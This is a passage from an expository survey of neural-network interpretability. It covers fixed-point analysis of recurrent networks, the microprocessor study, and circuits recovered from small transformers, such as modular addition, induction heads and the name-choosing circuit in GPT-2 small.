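3. Around each resulting point x\*, replace the network with the linear approximation F(x\* + d) ≈ F(x\*) + F′(x\*)d, where d is a small displacement. The eigenvalues of the matrix F′(x\*) give the rates at which displacements grow or shrink along particular directions.
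4. Work out how the network travels between these points.

One of their examples has only two variables, a and b. The rate of change of a is (1 − a²)b, and that of b is a/2 − b. Both rates are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Near (0, 0), a² is negligible, so the rates are roughly b and a/2 − b. The eigenvalues there are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the point is a saddle, with displacements growing in one direction and shrinking in another. At each of the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so both points are attractors. This system could store one bit. If it is resting at (−1, −½), a push past the boundary that runs through the saddle will make it settle at (1, ½).

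### The flip-flop task

Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units, with three inputs and three outputs, to remember three bits. Each input is usually zero but occasionally gives a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse until the next one.

| Event | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pulse of +1 on input 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
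| Pulse of +1 on input 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Another pulse of +1 on input 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Pulse of −1 on input 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Starting from 600 saved states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, each storing one combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, which lay between the attractors. The other two had four unstable directions each and "no obvious utility".

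To check that the network uses the saddles, they gradually increased the size of the pulse that changes the memory from (−1, −1, −1) to (+1, −1, −1), going from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the network closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the new memory. The saddle helps to explain how strong a pulse must be to change a bit. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which does not happen in networks designed to store eight patterns.

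### An algorithm or an alternative to one

For the flip-flop network, the analysis yields a finite automaton with eight states and six possible pulses. Of its 48 transitions, 24 flip a bit and 24 change nothing. Kolen's complaint that the analyst draws the boundaries between states largely doesn't apply here, because the network's own dynamics determine which network states settle into the same attractor. Those states will behave alike from then on, provided the network has time to settle between pulses. *Fixed Point Attractor Theory Bridges Structure and Function in C. elegans* applies the same idea to a small roundworm, treating attractors of its nervous system as the states of a machine that switches, for example, between crawling forwards and backwards.

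Another of Sussillo and Barak's networks is harder to describe as an algorithm. It had 200 units and produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. In the middle of each oscillation, they found a fixed point with two unstable directions, around which the network's state circled. A linear approximation of the dynamics near that point predicted the frequency very accurately. This dynamical description explains the wave well, but it is an alternative to an algorithm because it contains no sequence of steps. A programmer simulating the rotation would have to divide time into steps and choose how long each step was.

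A network of 100 units that averaged the last two pulses it had received falls between these cases. It stored the two values as a position on a nearly flat surface of slow points. When a pulse arrived, the newer value moved into the older one's place, the pulse became the newer value, and the network output the average of the two. This procedure is an algorithm, although its variables are continuous. Sussillo and Barak tested their account by replacing the network with a patchwork of linear approximations, which reproduced the storing of the new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and the shifting of the older value with an error of 0.074. The dynamics also show that the stored values drift, which the algorithm leaves out. The drift is too slow to matter much in a trial of about 30 seconds, but it is obvious after 1,000 seconds.

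None of this identifies which units or weights do what, since each fixed point is a pattern across the whole network. A list of fixed points can also be much longer than necessary. As *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* notes, a flip-flop task with N input lines gives 2^N fixed points. Twenty lines would give more than a million, but the rule "hold the last sign on each line" would still describe the task completely. To get from the list to the rule, someone has to notice that the lines do not affect one another.

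Sussillo and Barak had deliberately chosen simple tasks and did not know whether the method would work on harder ones. Other researchers later applied it to networks that perform many tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* calls the fixed points an interpretable "skeleton" and describes patterns of movement that a network reuses in different tasks, much as a programmer reuses a subroutine.

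### A chip whose design is known

A method of analysis is hard to test when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in Atari's games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and written an exact simulator. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

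Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into control signals. An instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which each store one number. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the analyses would lead them towards this description.

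They began by jamming the transistors in the "on" position one at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,560 transistors, this stopped all three games. For 200 it stopped two games, for 186 it stopped only one, and for 1,565 it made no difference. (These figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that affected only one game belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which that game happened to need while it was starting and the others did not, though a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

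The other analyses also found patterns.

| Analysis | Result | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how often a transistor switches on with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors strongly prefer a certain brightness | The five in the published examples have no direct connection with brightness |
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types, including some that hold data between ticks of the clock | There is only one physical type, in many different circuits |
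| Test whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* the accumulator does not influence them | The influence runs both ways |
| Summarise all 3,510 transistors by six patterns of activity | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they do not reveal what the instructions do |

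Some of these results are correct, and the sorting by connections found real groups. But nobody could infer from them an operation such as "add the contents of two registers". Starting a game uses most of the chip's operations in quick succession, so the activity of any part is related to many things at once. The analyses also treat transistors or regions as the units of explanation, while an engineer explains the chip by operations that many transistors carry out together.

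### Asking better questions of the chip

Jonas and Kording did not think the chip was impossible to understand. They suggested controlling exactly which code it runs, looking for parts within parts, and searching for particular components such as adders.

For example, a researcher could run a program that only adds. In binary, the column worth 8 sends a carry to the column worth 16. When the chip adds 3 and 5, this carry is 0 and the answer is 8. If the researcher forces the wire that seems to hold the carry to 1, the answer should be 24. The same change should add 16 to every other sum in which the carry was 0, unless the total becomes too large for the chip to store. This result would be strong evidence that the chip uses the carry and holds it on that wire, but only someone who already suspected that the chip adds in binary would think of the experiment.

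*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* criticizes the damage experiment for a different reason, that the parts of such a system are not independent. If either of two transistors can do a job, damaging one at a time will make both look useless. Detecting their role would require damaging both together, and 3,510 transistors form more than six million pairs.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests testing the chip module by module and then using the wiring to assemble the results into the engineers' description. It adds that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules this way. The same doubt applies to a trained network. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) recommends using such networks to test neuroscientists' methods but acknowledges that nobody knows the right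 answer for them either. The chip differs from a network because people designed it and therefore know its design.

### Describing the recipe instead of the result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, were more pessimistic about trained networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording therefore thought that, at least for the time being, the best account of the network was its recipe, meaning its architecture (which units connect to which), its objective (what counts as an error), its learning rule and the source of its data.

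They argued that a description must be compact to give people understanding, and that some tasks may have no compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a position in Go, and any small set leaves out many rules that matter. Recognising objects seems to be similar. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

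Their explanation is that most of what a network learns comes from a complicated world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording recommended that neuroscientists, too, should study how the brain learns and develops rather than describe everything it has learned.

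The recipe is useful to someone who wants to build a better network, but it doesn't explain why the finished network calls a particular photograph a cat. It also doesn't settle what kind of description the network needs. For example, Blair and Pollack's network became a four-state automaton after one extra pass through its training strings, and that pass hardly changed the recipe.

Lillicrap and Kording accepted that someone might find a language for describing trained networks. Their test was whether people could use it to write a network that recognises images, without training it. Huybrechs has done this for sorting, but sorting doesn't require knowledge of what objects look like. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) is also more hopeful. It accepts the training recipe as one compact description but points out that only certain sets of weights work, so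 those sets may share properties that would allow a shorter description. It also asks whether an account of vision has to include all of ImageNet.

### Explaining a system by what it had to do

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, agreed that there may be no short formula for a trained network. Their example of a good formula comes from V1, the first area of the brain's cortex to process what the eyes see. Many of its neurons respond to edges at a particular angle, and a simple equation describes their preferences fairly well. In its real-valued form it is

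g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2) × cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ)),

a patch of stripes that fades towards its borders. Anyone can see that changing θ turns the stripes and that changing f alters their spacing. But an early layer of a deep network trained to recognise objects predicts the responses of V1 neurons better than this equation does, and it has no comparable formula.

Cao and Yamins proposed another way to make such a system intelligible: explain why it had to turn out as it did. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. A harder task therefore has no more solutions than an easier one, and usually has fewer. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. If a brain and a network can both do the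 harder task, they are more likely to do it in similar ways.

Their main evidence is that networks trained only on labelled photographs can predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system. Early layers match early brain areas, and later layers match later ones. Untrained networks, shallower networks and the wrong layers all did worse. Nobody had fitted the networks' weights to brain recordings, so the match is strong evidence that the two systems have something in common, probably because the task shaped both.

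But having fewer solutions does not guarantee that the remaining ones are alike. By Cao and Yamins's definition, sorting lists of any length is harder than sorting lists of three, because any program that can do the first can also do the second. Yet many different algorithms can sort lists of any length. Cao and Yamins would reply that the architecture also rules out many solutions, and they admit that evolution may have settled on one of several good solutions by accident. How a network is trained can matter as well. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* describes networks trained on a timing task, in which a repeating cycle of activity was prominent only if training had included a preliminary procedure called shaping.

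Even if a task had only one solution, we would still have to find it. V1 has edge detectors because any good object recogniser must have them, but researchers still have to work out how later stages get from edges to "cat". Cao and Yamins advise researchers to begin with difficult, realistic tasks, because simple ones allow too many solutions. This may help them find a network that resembles the brain, but it makes the network much harder to analyse. Sussillo and Barak could identify a mechanism in their flip-flop network largely because the task was so simple.

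### No algorithm, or only a long one

The complete calculation that a network performs is already an algorithm, as Seiller grants, so Lillicrap and Kording, and Cao and Yamins, could show at most that a network has no description short enough for people to understand. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner distinguish an explanation that is not given from one that is not simple. Training produces a network without supplying an explanation. Researchers might still find one by analysing the network, but it might be too complicated to grasp, as the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta expects.

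The chip in the microprocessor study has a well-organised design that undergraduates learn, but the standard analyses missed it. The study is therefore evidence only that these methods can miss structure that exists. If similar methods find no short algorithm in a network, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Lillicrap and Kording's reasons to expect complexity apply more clearly to what a system knows than to what it does with that knowledge. A telephone directory has no short summary, but the procedure for looking up a name takes only a few lines. A network might also apply a fairly simple procedure to an enormous store of facts about the world. But the same weights in a network may both store the facts and carry out the procedure, whereas a directory's entries are separate from the instructions for using them.

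Go is a better example for their side, because skill at Go depends mostly on judgement rather than isolated facts. A short algorithm could still play perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end and choosing a move that guarantees the best result, but no computer could ever finish running it. An algorithm that works in a reasonable time may have to be long, and a network that picks good moves in a fraction of a second must be using something of that kind.

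The claim that such algorithms are too long for people to understand remains a conjecture. Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that understanding is impossible. Researchers have since proved that some versions of finding a network's circuits are computationally hard, but this limits how quickly anyone can be sure of finding an explanation, not how short the explanation is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes the opposite conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. People would then need to summarise only whatever lets a network handle examples it has never seen, not the facts about balloons. This conjecture is easiest to test on a task with a simple rule and a network small enough to analyse completely.

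## 2020 to 2026: complete algorithms from small transformers

Researchers have recovered their most complete algorithms from small transformers trained on tasks such as adding, copying and matching brackets. These tasks depend on very few facts about the world, whereas Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a network could have a short description if its task depends on countless facts. Mechanistic interpretability took shape around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues described circuits in image-recognition networks, including units that respond to curves. Many of its researchers have since turned to transformers, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

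### Inside a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. At first, these numbers depend only on the token and its position in the text. Each layer then adds a value to each number.

A layer usually has two parts, the first of which is a set of attention heads. For each position, a head computes two vectors, a query and a key. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more information the head copies from the earlier position. Researchers call this attending to that position. The second part is an ordinary layer of hidden units that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer scores every possible next token and predicts the one with the highest score.

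### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what it can no longer do. For example, if a researcher sets one attention head's output to zero and the model stops completing repeated phrases, the model was probably using that head to complete them.

Activation patching means replacing an activation with the corresponding activation from another input. For example, if a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after receiving an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that activation carries information about the city.

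Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output, and later layers may depend on the usual output, so researchers often replace an activation with its average over many similar inputs. If the inputs are sentences that all end just before a name, the average preserves the information that a name comes next but removes which name it is. Dawson's group had only correlations between activations and input features, whereas these two methods let an analyst check whether the rest of the network uses the information a unit carries.

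### Adding numbers by turning a circle

The best-known complete algorithm recovered from a small transformer comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The transformer had four attention heads and 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received the numbers as 113 different tokens, and nothing in the input indicated that 7 comes after 6.

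The algorithm is easier to follow modulo 5. The numbers 0 to 4 are placed around a circle, 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. These angles add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct, since 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 − 5 = 2.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it has to add angles indirectly.

1. The embedding turns each number into a cosine and a sine. For 3 these are −0.81 and −0.59, and for 4 they are 0.31 and −0.95.
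2. The attention heads and hidden units combine them according to two identities:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59
3. The output weights score each candidate answer, at angle C, by computing cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

The results of the second step are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees. The third step gives the following scores.

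| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle C | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

A single circle would leave the best candidate answers modulo 113 almost tied, so the network uses five circles at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency k, the number n is at an angle of 360kn/113 degrees. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.990 on the second. If all five circles count equally, that answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

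### Evidence from weights, ablations and training

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these waves in the weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were at all strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the weights from the hidden units to the output with an error of less than 0.55%. When the researchers measured the hidden units' activations along the ten matching directions, the cosines and sines of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variance in those measurements.

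They also intervened on the network. The table shows the loss, which is higher when the network gives less probability to the right answer. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas built from a single frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden units' activations | 0.00000012 |
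| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

The last two rows are especially strong evidence because removing everything the algorithm leaves out slightly improves the network's performance, while removing the part it describes makes the network do worse than guessing.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues explain a delayed improvement in training that researchers call grokking. The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly but failed on the others until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose quickly to nearly 100%. The researchers measured how well the network did at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the circles, although its test results hardly changed. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only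 when it then lost the memorised answers. The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking every weight, because the circles need smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without this rule or a similar one, their networks never made the jump.

The same trigonometry can appear in other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes it in an image-generating network that adds numbers presented as pictures.

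### The clock and the pizza

The second step requires multiplication, but a hidden unit only adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks avoid multiplying. They called the earlier algorithm the "clock" and described another, the "pizza", in networks that add modulo 59.

The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is at 252 degrees and 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 504 degrees, which is again the position of 2. Hidden units can double an angle using absolute values, which are easy to compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

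The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The algorithm multiplies every score by |cos((A − B)/2)|, which is small when the numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention they had fixed to always average the two inputs. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. That circle alone gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs, but three circles together reached 91.4%, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention did not show the pattern, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used the clock algorithm.

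In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks and concluded that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm, although they had seemed an ideal example of networks that compute the same function by different algorithms. Before its activation function, a typical hidden unit in either kind adds a wave that depends on the first number to a wave that depends on the second. The two waves nearly always line up. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that when they do, all the units with one frequency together encode only the position of the midpoint, which is what the pizza algorithm uses. They also found midpoints in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They think the clock algorithm could exist in theory but does not arise in practice.

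After this correction, the circles, the five frequencies and the final scoring in the original account are as well supported as before. The idea that the network multiplies cosines and sines in a separate step is doubtful, because the activation function can produce such products from a sum, much as squaring cos A + cos B gives a term 2 cos A cos B. The two kinds of network still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the scores depend on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.17 for one kind and 0.85 for the other. Someone who wants a detailed algorithm could still reasonably distinguish them.

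*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a coarser description that covers both. Units with the same frequency pick out numbers at regular intervals, roughly four apart for frequency 15 modulo 59, and the network chooses the answer on which the groups agree. Piercey and Dawson's network of family trees combined vague clues similarly. At the finer level, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling step only by running every possible input. That check shows that the hidden units double the angle, but not how.

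### Induction heads

Language models are much harder to analyse than networks that only add, but researchers have found some simple algorithms in them. One continues a repeated pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model can predict "sat" with two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" carries the information that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", the other head, called an induction head, attends to the position that carries this information and raises the score of "sat". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

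Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might be responsible for most of a transformer's in-context learning, meaning the improvement in its predictions as it gets further into a text. They studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads appeared early, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved too. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the in-context learning. They acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

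Other researchers later ablated induction heads in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all of them reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a task with artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that models with 8 and 20 billion parameters also did worse at pattern tasks when some of these heads could no longer attend in the usual way.

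These results are good evidence that large models use induction heads, but not that these heads account for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) identifies another mechanism, function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples illustrate.

### A circuit that chooses a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made a more ambitious attempt with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied which name the model adds to an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small preferred the right name (here, "Mary") to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

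One could solve this task by listing the names, discarding any that occur twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find attention heads that do something similar. They used a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect on one later part of the model at a time, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

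| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads, and induction heads with their partners | The second "John" | Record that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Use this record to reduce later heads' attention to "John" |
| Name-mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |

The full circuit has 26 heads. To test its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and measured how much higher the right name scored than the wrong one. The difference was 3.56 in the whole model, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, a faithfulness of 87%. They left the layers of hidden units in place, so the circuit covers only the attention heads.

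A faithful circuit may still omit parts that the model uses. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads, the lead shrank by only 5% because other heads compensated. They therefore also tested completeness. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have about the same effect on both. This held for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases showed that the circuit, though faithful, was incomplete. Removing some sets left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit's lead and the model's, equal to 87% of the original lead.

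If the model finds the answer by rejecting a repeated name, as this account holds, then mentioning the correct name, Mary, twice should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" did so, raising the share of wrong names from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%.

The faithfulness score depends heavily on how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes that seemed equally reasonable, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads or using activations from another sentence instead of averages. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the model's does. Even with the original procedure, the score varied a great deal from sentence to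 sentence, so the circuit and the model differ on many sentences in ways the average doesn't show.

The size of the circuit depends on the measure too. With the measure used in *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), three heads are enough to pass a threshold of 0.9, but no pair scores above 0.466. Researchers have also revised the roles of some heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work by McDougall and colleagues, who reclassified a head that lowers the right name's score as one that suppresses copying.

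Other models may share something simpler than this list of heads. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), altering a small set of directions in the activations reversed the answer in six models, from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-3.1. This shows where the information is, but not which steps use it.

### Programs that transformers can run

Wang and colleagues' circuit applies to one type of sentence, whereas a program should work on inputs of any length. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues, who had earlier extracted automata with L\*, introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. Two instructions, select and aggregate, together correspond to an attention head. Select determines which positions each position reads from, and aggregate averages the values at those positions. Other instructions change the values at each position separately,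 as hidden units do.

To find the most frequent letter in "abbab", for example, a RASP program can select every position and average the letters. The result is 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, so the answer is b.

David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr in 2023. It compiles programs written in RASP into the weights of a working transformer. Researchers can then test a method of analysis on a network whose algorithm they already know, much as Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes collections of 121 and 86 such programs. It also mentions that compiled networks often have more layers than they need, and that researchers have adjusted the compiled weights to resemble trained ones.

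Even with a known program, people can disagree about the right circuit. One compiled network outputs the proportion of letters so far that are x. Its attention head relies on information about each letter's position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Setting the connection that carries this information to zero breaks the network, but patching in the value from another input of the same length changes nothing. Three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes on this network and another one. Miller and colleagues showed that the answer key was based on setting connections to zero, while the methods used patching. With a key based on patching, all three methods could recover the circuits perfectly.

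### Decompiling trained transformers

Compiled networks contain a short program because researchers build them from one. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for programs in small transformers trained in the usual way.

Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a version of RASP. The rewriting is exact if one rescaling operation in each layer can be replaced by a simpler, linear one. The program is too long to be useful to a reader because it includes every path through the network. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter, it has 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes instructions that have little effect on the output and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple instructions such as "select the previous position". It accepts a program if the program's output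 matches the network's at every relevant position for at least 90% of test inputs. The 16-million-line program shrank to three lines, which average the letters and choose the most frequent one, as in the example above.

The method produced the induction-head algorithm for a network that copies strings with no repeated letters. Given the string "cat" and a separator, the program works as follows.

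| Latest token | What the program finds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | The first letter, by a special rule | c |
| c | The letter that came after c | a |
| a | The letter that came after a | t |
| t | No further letter | end marker |

We can see from this program that it would fail on "banana", because different things follow the letter a.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least some networks handled the longer inputs, and the method found programs for those networks. It found no program for the three tasks on which every network failed with longer inputs. Among the formal languages, it found programs for nine of the fourteen that at least one network handled at the longer lengths, and for none of the three that no network handled.

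This pattern supports the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms behind a network's ability to generalise. But the tasks all have simple rules, and Huang and colleagues kept the networks that handled long inputs best. Failing to find a program is also weak evidence that a network has none, since the method found no program for five of the languages even though the networks had learned to handle longer strings. A program can also match a network on 90% of inputs but miss something systematic about the other 10%, as automata extracted from recurrent networks sometimes did.

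### Training a transformer to be readable

In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make the network itself simpler. While training models on Python code, they kept setting all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 tasks, such as closing a bracket or telling whether a variable holds a set or a string. On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit mentioned earlier came from this work and needed only nine connections.

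The bracket circuit shows how knowing a model's algorithm can reveal a weakness that a test score would miss. The model must close a simple list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and another applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

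One of Huang and colleagues' networks also averages brackets but avoids this problem. It tracks brackets nested up to four deep, and its program compares the averages with the share of a start marker, which occurs exactly once. In a text of n tokens, the marker's share is 1/n. If there are two more opening than closing brackets, their shares differ by 2/n, which is twice the marker's share at any length. A score on short inputs would not distinguish the two methods, but a reader can tell from the programs which one should work on longer inputs.

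*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have a meaning of their own, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ordinary ones.

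Researchers have also begun to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, by training a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into an ordinary model's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" activation from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in related ways, but it doesn't show that they share the rest of the algorithm.

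So far, the accounts that cover most of what a network does come from the smallest networks.

| Work | Network | Task | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One layer, 512 hidden units | Addition modulo 113 | Nearly the whole algorithm, with one step now in dispute |
| Huang and colleagues | Mostly one to four layers | Copying, sorting, counting and simple formal languages | Programs that match at least 90% of the network's answers |
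| Gao and colleagues | Sparse models of Python code | 20 choices between two completions | Small circuits for the tasks, three of them explained by hand |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | One type of sentence | Roles for 26 attention heads, with known gaps |
| Olsson and colleagues, and later ablations | Up to 20 billion parameters | Continuing a pattern | One mechanism among several |

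Nanda and colleagues' network is easier to explain completely than GPT-2 small, partly because it is smaller and partly because it only does addition. They could test it on every possible input and account for almost all of its activity, whereas GPT-2 small uses the same attention heads for many kinds of text. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be reducible to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but they suggest that it may contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads already indicate. Gao and colleagues think it possible that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

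## 2021 to 2026: testing whether a network implements an algorithm

A network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm's intermediate values correspond to states inside the network, and changing one of those states affects the answer just as changing the corresponding value would. Nanda and colleagues and Wang and colleagues checked their accounts mainly by removing parts of a network and measuring how much worse it performed. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general test, which works for any algorithm someone can write down in advance.

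### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. It might add x and y first and then add z. To test this, a researcher picks a location in the network that might hold x + y and performs an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching with an exact prediction of the output. The researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and records the activations at that location. The researcher then runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replacing the activations at that location with the recorded ones. If the network adds z to the x + y stored there, it should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

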